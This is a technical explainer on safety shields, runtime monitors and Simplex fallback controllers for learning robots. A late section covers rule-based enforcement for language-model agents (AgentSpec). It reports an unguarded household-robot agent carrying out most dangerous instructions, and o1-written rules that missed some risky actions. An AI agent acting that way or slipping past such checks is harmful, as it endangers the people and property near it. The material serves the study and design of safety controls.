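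### What a state has to contain

Many safety specifications depend on past events as well as the current position. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. After the valve opens or closes, it must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. While it is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second and possibly nothing flows out, so opening it can add 6 litres before it may close again, and the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Enforcing the three-second rule requires tracking how long ago the valve last moved. An automaton does this, as it does for tasks in synthesis, and the combined game has 602 states.

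Speed matters for a similar reason. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, point out that a car one metre from a wall is safe when parked but lethal at high speed. Their method calculates speed and acceleration from recent positions. If $s_t$ is the position at time $t$ and each step lasts one unit of time, the speed is $s_t-s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is $s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}$. Suppose a robot has just moved three cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It needs another $2+1=3$ cells to stop, so any state with an obstacle in those three cells is dangerous.

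A limit on acceleration involves three successive positions, but Cano and colleagues prove that the shield only has to store two, because the move being checked supplies the third. They also solve the game for speed first, so the program doesn't have to check acceleration for sequences of positions that already break the speed limit.

### All the safe actions, or one good one

Synthesis would add the robot's task to the alley model and return one action for each state. When the robot is in cell 3 and the person is in cell 1, for instance, that action would be to stay or to enter the doorway, whichever served the task better. The shield allows both actions and leaves the learning agent to find out which is better.

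In game theory, the shield is also a strategy, but it returns a set of actions. Cano and colleagues call a winning strategy maximally permissive if it allows every run that any other winning strategy allows. Such a strategy is the least intrusive shield, since it blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. It therefore maximises permissiveness, the amount of safe behaviour that a shield leaves open, within the limits of the model. Even so, the learner has nothing to decide in seven of the nine winning states in the alley, because only one action is safe.

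Engineers usually compute a shield before the robot runs, as they do a synthesised strategy, and often with the same software. For example, Tempest, the shield program that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) extend in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, is built on Storm, one of the two model checkers used for the pavement study. Synthesis returns one choice, whereas shielding returns all the safe ones and leaves the learner to choose among them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls shielding policy-agnostic, because the same shield works with any policy.

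Leaving performance to the learner is useful when the designer cannot specify it. In the water tank, the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how. The safety rules are known, so a program can compute the shield from them, and the agent can learn by trial and error which levels save energy.

The shield does not ensure that the agent completes its task. In the alley, it allows the robot to stay in the doorway forever. As a partial remedy, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes blocking actions that would make the goal unreachable, such as draining a drone's battery too far from its destination. This ensures arrival only under further assumptions, for example that the agent keeps exploring and eventually tries every action the shield allows.

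### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before each decision. The agent then learns in an MDP without the unsafe actions. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, and several standard algorithms have a version that does.

A post-shield checks each action after the agent chooses it, passing safe actions on unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safe action most similar to the agent's choice, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

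When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent could record the reward for either the action it chose or the replacement. Suppose the robot is in cell 3, the person is in cell 2 and the agent chooses to go left. The shield sends the robot into the doorway instead, and the agent receives the usual reward of −1 for a step. If the agent records this −1 for "left", it learns that driving at the person is as harmless as entering the doorway. That does no damage while the shield is active, because the shield replaces "left" with "doorway" every time. Alternatively, the agent can record the −1 for "doorway" and a penalty for "left", so that it learns to avoid going left there without ever causing a crash.

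Alshiekh and colleagues consider both options acceptable as long as the shield stays on after training, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out, since otherwise the reward would be linked to an action that didn't produce it.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn about safety when they train with a shield. The agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake collects apples and must not run into the other. Some trained with an ordinary shield and others with an "informed" one, which also gave a penalty of 100 points for each action it blocked. In one experiment, the reward encouraged agents to cut off the opponent, and each trained agent then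 played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent that had trained without a shield won 870 games, compared with 698 for the agent trained with the ordinary shield and 776 for the best agent trained with an informed shield.

With the shield back on, every agent won between 906 and 925 games. Those trained behind a shield had therefore learned to play well but relied on the shield to keep them safe. The penalties helped only in part. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because an informed shield penalises a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, and an agent learns less easily from that penalty than from the collision itself.

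A learning algorithm that settles on a good policy in an ordinary MDP will also do so with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP and the same proof applies to it. This holds only if the shield follows fixed rules and the agent can observe any memory the shield uses, such as the time since the valve last moved.

### Allowing a small risk

The shields so far block every action that could lead to a crash, however improbable. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use an MDP instead, in which the others move at random with known probabilities. They estimate these by counting how often the others make each move when the agent is, say, near and to the north. The risk of an action, $r(s,a)$, is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, on the assumption that the agent then acts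 as safely as possible. The shield has a threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and allows an action $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot r(s,a)\;\leq\;\min_{a'} r(s,a').$$

The right-hand side is the risk of the safest available action. Suppose the robot's risk is 2 per cent if it waits, 3 per cent if it goes round the person and 10 per cent if it passes in front of her. With $\delta=1$, the shield allows only waiting. With $\delta=0.5$, it allows risks of up to twice the minimum, so the robot may also go round her. With $\delta=0.2$, it allows all three actions. A higher threshold makes the shield stricter.

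Because the threshold is relative, the agent can always take the safest action. But the rule has odd effects at the extremes. If one action has no risk at all, any positive $\delta$ blocks an action with a risk of one in a million. If the safest action has a risk of 40 per cent, $\delta=0.5$ allows one with a risk of 80 per cent.

A strict shield can leave the agent stuck, and Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening to free it. The program lowers $\delta$ slightly when the agent stops making progress and restores it when progress resumes. In the example, $\delta=0.7$ allows risks of up to about 2.9 per cent, so the robot can only wait. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.6 raises the limit to about 3.3 per cent, and the robot can go round the person. Changing $\delta$ takes no new model checking, because the shield has already stored the risk of each action in a table. The rule needs care near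 people, since a robot may have stopped because somebody is standing in its way.

Later work often uses an absolute threshold. The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if its risk is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the robot may wait or go round the person, however small the risk of the safest action is. In some states every action may exceed the limit, and the shield then needs a fallback, such as braking or allowing only the least risky action. With either kind of threshold, the shield checks each decision separately, so neither caps the risk of a whole run, as Heck and colleagues point out.

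Probabilistic shields usually consider only a limited number of future steps, called the horizon. If each step carried an unavoidable crash risk of 1 per cent, the risk would be about 10 per cent over 10 steps and more than 99 per cent over 500. Over an unlimited time, a crash would be certain whichever action was chosen, so the shield could not compare actions by their risk. Errors in the estimated probabilities also add up as the horizon grows.

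### What the model can leave out

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Each dot doubles the number of states because it is either present or eaten, so about 126 dots multiply the number by $10^{38}$. Synthesising the best strategy for the whole game would require modelling the dots, because they determine the score. But the dots don't affect how the ghosts move, so the shield's safety model can leave them out. This reduces the model of the classic maze from roughly $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

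How much a pavement robot's model could shrink in this way depends on what influences the person. The model could leave out the robot's own errands, such as the parcels still to deliver, but it would have to keep the litter, obstacles and waypoints because they affect where the person walks.

Alshiekh and colleagues require the simplified model, called an abstraction, to include everything the real environment can do, so that it hides no danger. It may also include things that cannot happen, but then the shield may block safe actions, a tendency called conservativeness. In one of their experiments, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. Its neural network received the exact position and heading, but the shield only needed to know on which sides a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The program computed the shield in two seconds.

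If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as a win for the robot, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the alley, this would happen if the person stepped into the doorway. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for MDPs whose probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets. A shield computed on a suitable finite abstraction also keeps the full system within its safety specification and always leaves the agent a way to continue.

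Even $10^{12}$ states are too many to check at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore examined each decision separately with a horizon of 10 steps, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive in that time, and checked the remaining ghosts one at a time. Each model then had about a million states. If the risks of meeting two ghosts are 10 and 20 per cent and are independent, the risk of meeting at least one is $0.1+0.2-0.1\times0.2=0.28$, or 28 per cent.

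For a 9×7 maze with one ghost, this took 5,912 model-checking runs and about 10 minutes on one processor core. The largest maze, 27×25 with four ghosts, took 269,426 runs and five and a half hours. The runs are independent, so they can be split across several cores.

Treating the ghosts separately can make the combined risk look too low, because the best escape from one may lead towards another. Jansen and colleagues report that with three or four ghosts, the shield often saved the player but could not stop the ghosts from surrounding it before it finished the game. They attribute this to the short horizon. People walking in a group pose a similar problem because their movements are not independent.

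### Computing the shield on the way

An online shield spreads this computation over the run and covers only the decisions the robot faces. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a service robot in a corridor, which has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end. As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield works out where everyone else might be when it gets there. For each of these situations, it computes the risk of each direction the robot could take next, over a fixed number of further steps. If somebody turns a corner in the meantime, the shield can discard the situations that are no longer possible and update the result. When the robot reaches the end, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky.

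In the Snake game, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest measured case. With 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest case took about three. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the roughly six hours it took to compute the largest Pac-Man shield in advance, with a horizon of 10 steps. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but the online method avoids analysing thousands of situations that never arise. It also suits places that change, because a new bin on the pavement only has to be included in the next small model.

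The method has no upper limit on its computing time, so the robot may reach a decision before the shield is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the robot has an alternative, such as waiting. Waiting is not always safe near people. The method is also unsuitable for a robot that must decide at every step, because there is almost no time between decisions and the number of possible futures becomes too large. If the horizon is too short, the robot can reach a state where every action is risky, so Könighofer and colleagues advise looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

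### Generating the model and the shield automatically

For most of this period, using a shield required someone who could write a formal model and connect the model checker to the learning program. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published two tools that automate much of this work. MiniGridSafe adds slippery floors and other moving characters to MiniGrid, a popular collection of simple grid worlds for reinforcement learning. It translates each grid world into PRISM's modelling language. If the world has other characters, the translation treats them as opponents and produces a stochastic game; otherwise, it produces an MDP.

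TempestPy, a Python library, then computes and stores the risk of every action in every state. The user supplies the safety property and an absolute threshold, and the library adds a pre-shield or post-shield to a standard training program. The user can change the threshold later without repeating the model checking. The whole process, from grid world to shielded training, fits in a short script.

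Pranger and Könighofer also made the computation for stochastic games more reliable. Value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so a program that stops when the values barely change may report a risk that is too low. Sound methods of the kind they added also compute an upper bound and stop only when the two bounds are close.

They demonstrated the tools on two grids and averaged the results over five training runs. In one grid, the agent had to pass a pool of lava on slippery tiles, where it slid sideways with a probability of 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shields made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava, and it had only a few accidents during training. Without a shield, the agent eventually reached the goal fairly reliably but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

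In the other grid, a second character patrolled a fixed route and the agent had to avoid being caught. The shield used a threshold of zero and was built on the assumption that this character might do anything. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the character, while the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to avoid it and was caught more and more often. The worst-case assumption still left the agent enough freedom to do its task in this small grid.

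Tempest still lists every state explicitly, so the method only works for small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods. Obtaining a model outside a grid world is a harder problem. MiniGridSafe can generate one automatically because the rules of the simulated world already exist as a program, but no such program exists for people on a pavement. In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) described an accurate model of the environment as the central assumption of shielding and discussed recent progress in learning such models from data.

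## What does a runtime monitor do, and what must be added to it?

A runtime monitor that only detects violations is easier to build than a shield because it doesn't need a model of the people nearby. However, it can't protect them unless something else acts on its verdict.

### From a run to a verdict

A monitor is a function $M$ from finite runs to verdicts. For a run $u$ and a property $\varphi$,

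$$M(u)=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first two verdicts are final, so the monitor can stop observing once it reaches either, as Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier explain in *What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2011).

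For example, the rule "the robot never moves fast within two metres of a person", where "fast" means above 0.5 metres per second, is written $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{near}\wedge\mathit{fast})$, with $\wedge$ for "and". The monitor compares each reading with the two limits and stores only whether the robot has ever been near and fast at once.

| Time | Distance to person | Robot's speed | Verdict |
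|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 3.1 m | 1.2 m/s | Undecided |
| 0.5 s | 2.3 m | 1.2 m/s | Undecided |
| 1.0 s | 1.9 m | 0.4 m/s | Undecided |
| 1.5 s | 1.8 m | 0.9 m/s | Violated |
| 2.0 s | 2.6 m | 0.3 m/s | Violated |

This monitor never reports "satisfied", because the robot could always break the rule later. A monitor for "the robot eventually reaches the goal" may report "satisfied" but never "violated".

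A monitor can never give a final verdict on some properties. Suppose the robot must eventually halt after every press of a stop button. However long the run, the robot may still halt after the latest press, and it may fail to halt after a future one. Falcone and colleagues discuss a similar request-and-acknowledgement property. They favour splitting "undecided" into "currently true" and "currently false", depending on whether the run would satisfy the property if it ended now. The verdict is then "currently false" from each press until the robot halts, so an operator can at least see that a halt is outstanding.

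### Why "violated" comes too late

In the table, the verdict changes when the robot is already moving fast beside a person. That helps an engineer find the fault, but the person has already been in danger. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that most runtime verification methods analyse only the observed run, not what the environment could do next. They warn that for a learning agent in the physical world, a correction that starts at the violation may come too late.

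A robot can still be obeying a rule when it is too late to avoid breaking it, as in the dangerous states of the alley. For example, a robot 2.1 metres from a person and moving at 1.5 metres per second complies with the two-metre rule, but to keep complying it would have to lose most of its speed within 10 centimetres.

A warning also needs someone or something that can respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor radioed three times, but the pilot could not hear them. A system saved him by predicting the collision with the ground, rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft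 up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A monitor that protects people needs the same two additions, a prediction and a fallback controller.

### What a monitor can enforce

Monitoring reports on a run, while runtime enforcement changes it. Falcone and colleagues describe an enforcement monitor as a filter between a program and the outside world. The filter must be sound, meaning that its output satisfies the property being enforced, and transparent, meaning that it interferes as little as possible. It leaves a correct run unchanged and cuts an incorrect one back to its longest correct beginning. It can halt the program, hold events back, release them later, or switch itself off once the property can no longer be violated.

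The first enforcement monitors could only halt a program, which is enough to enforce safety properties. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described monitors that could also suppress and insert events. These monitors could enforce some liveness properties, contrary to the common belief that monitors can enforce only safety properties.

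Falcone and colleagues prove that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties. If an infinite run satisfies a response property, so do infinitely many of its beginnings. All safety properties are response properties, and so are all guarantee properties, which become true and stay true once a specified event has happened.

| Class | Example | Final verdict a monitor can reach | Enforceable? |
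|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robot is never fast near a person | Violated | Yes |
| Guarantee | The robot eventually reaches the goal | Satisfied | Yes |
| Response | The robot eventually halts after every press of the stop button | None | Yes |
| Persistence | From some moment on, the robot stays in its dock forever | None | No |

The last example fails because a robot keeps leaving its dock and coming back. Its infinite run is incorrect, but each return produces a longer beginning that looks correct, so there is no longest one at which the filter could cut the run. The filter would need the whole infinite run to determine which return was the last.

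These results suit software better than robots. A filter can hold back a bank transfer until it has more information, but if it holds back a steering command, the robot and the person near it keep moving. Könighofer and colleagues list this among the special difficulties of enforcement in physical systems, where the enforcer has to decide immediately because it cannot halt the environment. A property can also be enforceable even if the filter does nothing to bring it about. For example, a filter enforces "the robot eventually reaches the goal" by releasing nothing until the goal is reached, which keeps failed runs from getting out but doesn't bring the robot any closer.

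A shield is a kind of runtime enforcement that avoids the timing problem by using a model to work out in advance what the environment could do after each action.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Könighofer and colleagues note that for robots that move continuously instead of from cell to cell, no algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer in every case. The Simplex architecture aims only to keep the system in states from which one particular fallback controller can keep it safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the task and does not have to be proven safe. A fallback controller guarantees safety but may perform less well. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, switches to the fallback controller when they may lead to danger, and switches back once the system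 is safe and stable.

The decision module must be able to identify the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. If the fallback controller starts in one of them, every later state is recoverable too. A shield's winning region is similar but usually larger, because it contains every state from which some strategy could stay safe, while the recoverable states depend on one controller. For example, if a robot can avoid a collision only by swerving, its state is in the winning region but is not recoverable by a controller that can only brake.

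For the two-metre rule, we can derive the switching condition from the braking distance. Suppose the robot has a top speed of $v=1.5$ metres per second and the fallback controller brakes at $b=2$ metres per second squared until the speed falls to $s=0.5$ metres per second. The reaction time, $\tau=0.3$ seconds, covers sensing, computing and the delay before the brakes act. In the worst case, the person walks straight towards the robot at $w=1.6$ metres per second.

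During the reaction time the robot covers 0.45 metres. Braking then takes 0.5 seconds and another 0.5 metres. In those 0.8 seconds the person covers 1.28 metres. To leave two metres between them at the end, the distance at the start must be at least

$$d=2+v\tau+\frac{v^2-s^2}{2b}+w\left(\tau+\frac{v-s}{b}\right)=2+0.45+0.50+1.28=4.23\ \text{metres}.$$

If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the gap can shrink by $(1.5+1.6)\times0.1=0.31$ metres between two checks, so the module should switch at 4.54 metres. The 2020 paper describes it as common to shrink the recoverable region in this way, by a margin that depends on how much the state can change in one time step.

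The person's own movement accounts for 1.44 of the 4.54 metres. If she runs at 3 metres per second instead, the gap could shrink to 0.74 metres by the time the robot has slowed. If she stays within the assumed speed, the rule still holds after the switch, because the fallback controller never exceeds 0.5 metres per second near anyone. The robot may still touch her at that speed, which the rule permits.

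This calculation doesn't use any information about how the high-performance controller works. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main advantage, since the safety proof doesn't get harder as that controller becomes more complex, and engineers can update the controller without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority, because a learned controller may propose any action but controls the machine only while the assurance mechanism allows it.

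The switching condition determines how cautious the monitor is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that a Simplex design's success depends on a switching rule that is safe without sacrificing performance, and that the description of the recoverable region limits how good the rule can be. The formula above, for instance, assumes that the person is always walking towards the robot, so it triggers the brakes even when someone 4 metres away is walking off.

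Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative to switching, a filter that changes the desired command only as much as necessary. With the same numbers, a robot 4 metres from a person could continue at about 1.2 metres per second, because it can still slow down in time from that speed.

### Separation distances for robot arms

Industrial safety rules contain almost the same sum. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must slow down or stop in time to keep a protective distance of

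$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+B+C+Z.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the reaction time, $T_s$ the stopping time and $B$ the braking distance. $C$ is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it must use 1.6 metres per second. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's requirements.

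Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. With 0.2 metres for $C$ and 0.1 for $Z$, the protective distance is $0.64+0.10+0.15+0.20+0.10=1.19$ metres. The person's walking accounts for 0.64 metres, more than half the total. If the arm slows to a quarter of that speed with the same brakes, the distance falls to about 0.61 metres, so the arm can keep working when someone comes closer. The method requires a limit on the person's speed but no model of her intentions.

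### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

Braking on the spot is a poor fallback for a car in the middle of a junction. In a 2020 design by Christian Pek and others, the car instead computes a new fallback for each situation. Its planner proposes a trajectory, and a verification program works out every place other road users could reach at each moment if they obey the traffic rules. The car may follow the next stretch of its trajectory only if a fail-safe trajectory branches off at the end of that stretch, avoids all those places and leads to a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable spot. If the program doesn't find one in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory verified in the previous round.

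The safety argument is that the car starts with a verified way out and never begins a new stretch without another. Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and its next stretch would last half a second. It would cover 5 metres in that time and need 6.25 more to stop, stopping 11.25 metres ahead. A pedestrian stands 11 metres ahead and 2 metres from the lane. At 2 metres per second she could step into the lane after one second, when the car would still be moving. The program therefore rejects the stretch, and the car brakes at once and stops nearly 5 metres short of her.

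If a person may lawfully cross, it doesn't matter how likely they are to do so. The guarantee is only that the car will not cause an accident, so someone who breaks the traffic rules may still end up in its path.

Checking a fallback while the system runs also removes the need to prove the fallback controller safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that a Simplex design remains safe if runtime checks replace that proof. The fallback controller can then even be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

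### When the world departs from the model

Every prediction so far depends on figures such as a maximum walking speed or a braking rate. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system deviates significantly from its model. A second monitor can at least detect such a deviation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) develops this idea for learning agents as justified speculative control. A theorem prover first shows that certain control choices keep the modelled system safe. The ModelPlex tool then turns the proved model into conditions that a program can check during the run. One condition tests whether an action is among those the proof covers, and another tests whether the latest change in the world is one the model allows. As long as the observed changes match the model, the agent learns by choosing among the verified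 actions, much as it would behind a pre-shield.

Once reality departs from the model, the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. The agent may then take any action, including an unverified one, which is what "speculative" refers to. In Simplex, by contrast, the trusted controller takes over in an emergency. Fulton and Platzer's agent does not have to fall back on the trusted controller because that controller's safety proof relied on the same model and no longer applies. Instead, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to steer back towards states that the model does cover. According to the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, this makes unsafe behaviour less likely, but it does not guarantee safety.

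Hamilton's *A Short Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives results for a simulated car that has to follow another without crashing or falling behind. The ordinary learner used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures below are for 100,000 training steps, and each row covers 12,848 outcomes. In the disturbed version, the simulation shifted the distance between the cars by 2 units in 5 per cent of cases, and the model did not allow for these shifts.

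| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | Q-learning alone | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitor prevented every crash when the model was right. When the model was slightly wrong, it prevented all but five, though the proof allows none. But the car fell behind in 96 per cent of cases, so it avoided crashes mainly by hanging back. It is hard to justify a robot trying unverified actions around people when it could stop instead, even though nobody has proved that stopping is safe in situations the model doesn't cover.

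### Learning how wrong a prediction can be

A robot that assumes people move at a worst-case speed brakes even for those who are walking away. A learned predictor of where people are going would make it less cautious, but the predictor's errors have no obvious limit. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a limit that holds with a chosen probability, and it works with any predictor.

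Suppose a predictor estimates a person's path over the next second. The designer collects $n$ walks that the predictor did not see in training and records, for each, the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position. To allow a failure probability of $\delta$, the designer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes as the limit $q$ the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

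where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 walks and $\delta=0.05$, this is the 190th error. If that error is 0.6 metres, the monitor draws a circle of radius 0.6 metres around each predicted position and raises an alarm when the robot's planned path brings it too close to a circle.

The guarantee requires the new walk to come from the same source as the recorded ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 190 is at least 95 per cent. The method assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed or how good the predictor is, though a poor predictor produces larger circles. A 5 per cent failure rate requires at least 19 recorded walks, and a 0.1 per cent rate at least 999. With fewer walks, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no finite limit exists.

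Using the largest error of each walk matters because, if the designer instead calibrated each of ten predicted positions separately with a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 50 per cent.

In the switching example, the person could cover up to 1.44 metres in any direction before the robot had slowed. A 0.6-metre circle around a good prediction leaves the robot much more room, but about one walk in twenty may leave the circles. The 95 per cent is an average over walks, so those failures may occur mostly in one group, such as children who suddenly run. It also applies only if people behave as they did in the recordings, and walks recorded without a robot do not show how people react to one.

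### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as running code, sending money or moving a robot arm. Usually nobody has a model of everything those actions could affect, so developers cannot compute a shield or a recoverable region. They can still check each action against written rules before it takes effect.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. A rule for bank transfers might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model re-evaluate its plan. The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and at the end of the task.

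Wang and colleagues first tested handwritten rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 750 risky instructions, and by their counts it tried to run code in 422 cases. Manual inspection showed that 58 of these programs lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91 per cent. Most of the programs the rules missed involved side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. The rules were also sometimes too strict, since people who inspected the 333 flagged programs let 58 through as harmless.

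A second test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions that involved breaking or dropping things and 69 per cent of those that involved property damage. With 12 rules, it carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of suitable objects, covered 96 risky scenarios. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules in place. In a third test, on self-driving software, the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average for both the code agent and the household robot, whose tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

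These results show that the rules catch the dangers they were written for. Wang and colleagues based the rules on the risk descriptions in the test sets, so a clean score is weak evidence that they would catch dangers nobody has listed. The code rules also inspect a program's text, not its effects. A rule that looks for a delete command can miss a program that deletes the same file another way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through a program would make detection more accurate. Checking actions one by one also doesn't reveal whether several permitted actions are harmful together.

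Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading language model at the time, write them. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in unseen test cases and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. The results for the household robot are unclear because the paper describes one figure in two ways. In one place it gives a precision of 95.56 per cent, which normally means the share of blocked tasks that were risky, and a recall of 70.96 per cent, the share of risky tasks that were blocked. Elsewhere it gives 95.56 per cent as the share of risky tasks blocked. The rules miss either about one risky task in twenty or more than one in four, depending on which description is right.

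Some of the faulty rules were too strict and others too lax. One banned pouring altogether, even for watering plants, while another did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. For the self-driving software, o1 wrote a rule that stops the car abruptly when an obstacle is within five metres. At 10 metres per second, even a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the rule would trigger too late to prevent a collision.

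## Do the three approaches promise the same thing?

As an example, a robot has to pass two doorways, one after the other. At each doorway it can go or wait. Going takes 1 step, but with probability 0.06 a person steps out and the robot hits them. Waiting for the doorway to clear and then driving past takes 3 steps and carries no risk. The robot should be quick, but its risk of a collision over the whole run may be at most 0.1. A collision ends the run, so the step counts below cover only runs without one.

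The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand. They show that a synthesised strategy, a shield and a monitor can all meet their guarantees on the same task even though those guarantees differ.

### One limit on risk, several answers

If the robot goes at both doorways, it gets past each one safely with probability 0.94, so its total risk is

$$1-0.94^2=0.1164.$$

This takes only 2 steps but breaks the limit. Going once and waiting once has a risk of 0.06 and takes 4 steps. Waiting twice has no risk and takes 6 steps.

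Synthesis compares these possibilities before the robot moves. If the strategy may not use chance, the best one goes once and waits once, which leaves 0.04 of the permitted risk unused. A randomised strategy can use the rest. It goes at the first doorway and, if there was no collision, goes at the second with probability $q$. The limit then requires

$$0.06+0.94\times0.06\times q\;\leq\;0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\;\leq\;\frac{0.04}{0.0564}\approx0.71.$$

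With the largest permitted $q$, about 70 per cent of the collision-free runs take 2 steps and the rest take 4, for an average of 2.61. Tossing a coin helps here because the limit on risk conflicts with the goal of speed.

The designer can promise both a risk of at most 0.1 and an average of 2.61 steps, because the same strategy achieves both. These guarantees hold only within the model, but they don't depend on what a learning agent later does.

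A classical shield, the kind computed for the alley, blocks every action that could lead to a collision. It therefore blocks "go" at both doorways, and the robot takes 6 steps with no risk. This guarantee about harm is stronger than the specification requires, and it holds for any number of doorways because the risk at each one is zero. But, as in the alley, the guarantee doesn't cover time. The robot arrives here only because waiting includes driving past afterwards.

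A per-step probabilistic shield with an absolute threshold of 0.1 allows an action if the lowest risk the robot can still achieve afterwards is within that threshold. At the first doorway, the robot could go now and wait later, with a risk of 0.06, so the shield allows "go". At the second doorway, the risk ahead is again 0.06, so the shield allows "go" again. A robot that goes both times has a total risk of 0.1164, which exceeds the threshold although each decision passed the check. If it went at ten such doorways, the total risk would be about 0.46.

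### A monitor's promise depends on its sensor and its fallback

Now suppose the robot's main controller always goes, and a monitor watches for people about to step out. It detects five out of six. When nobody is coming, it raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. After any alarm, a fallback controller makes the robot wait.

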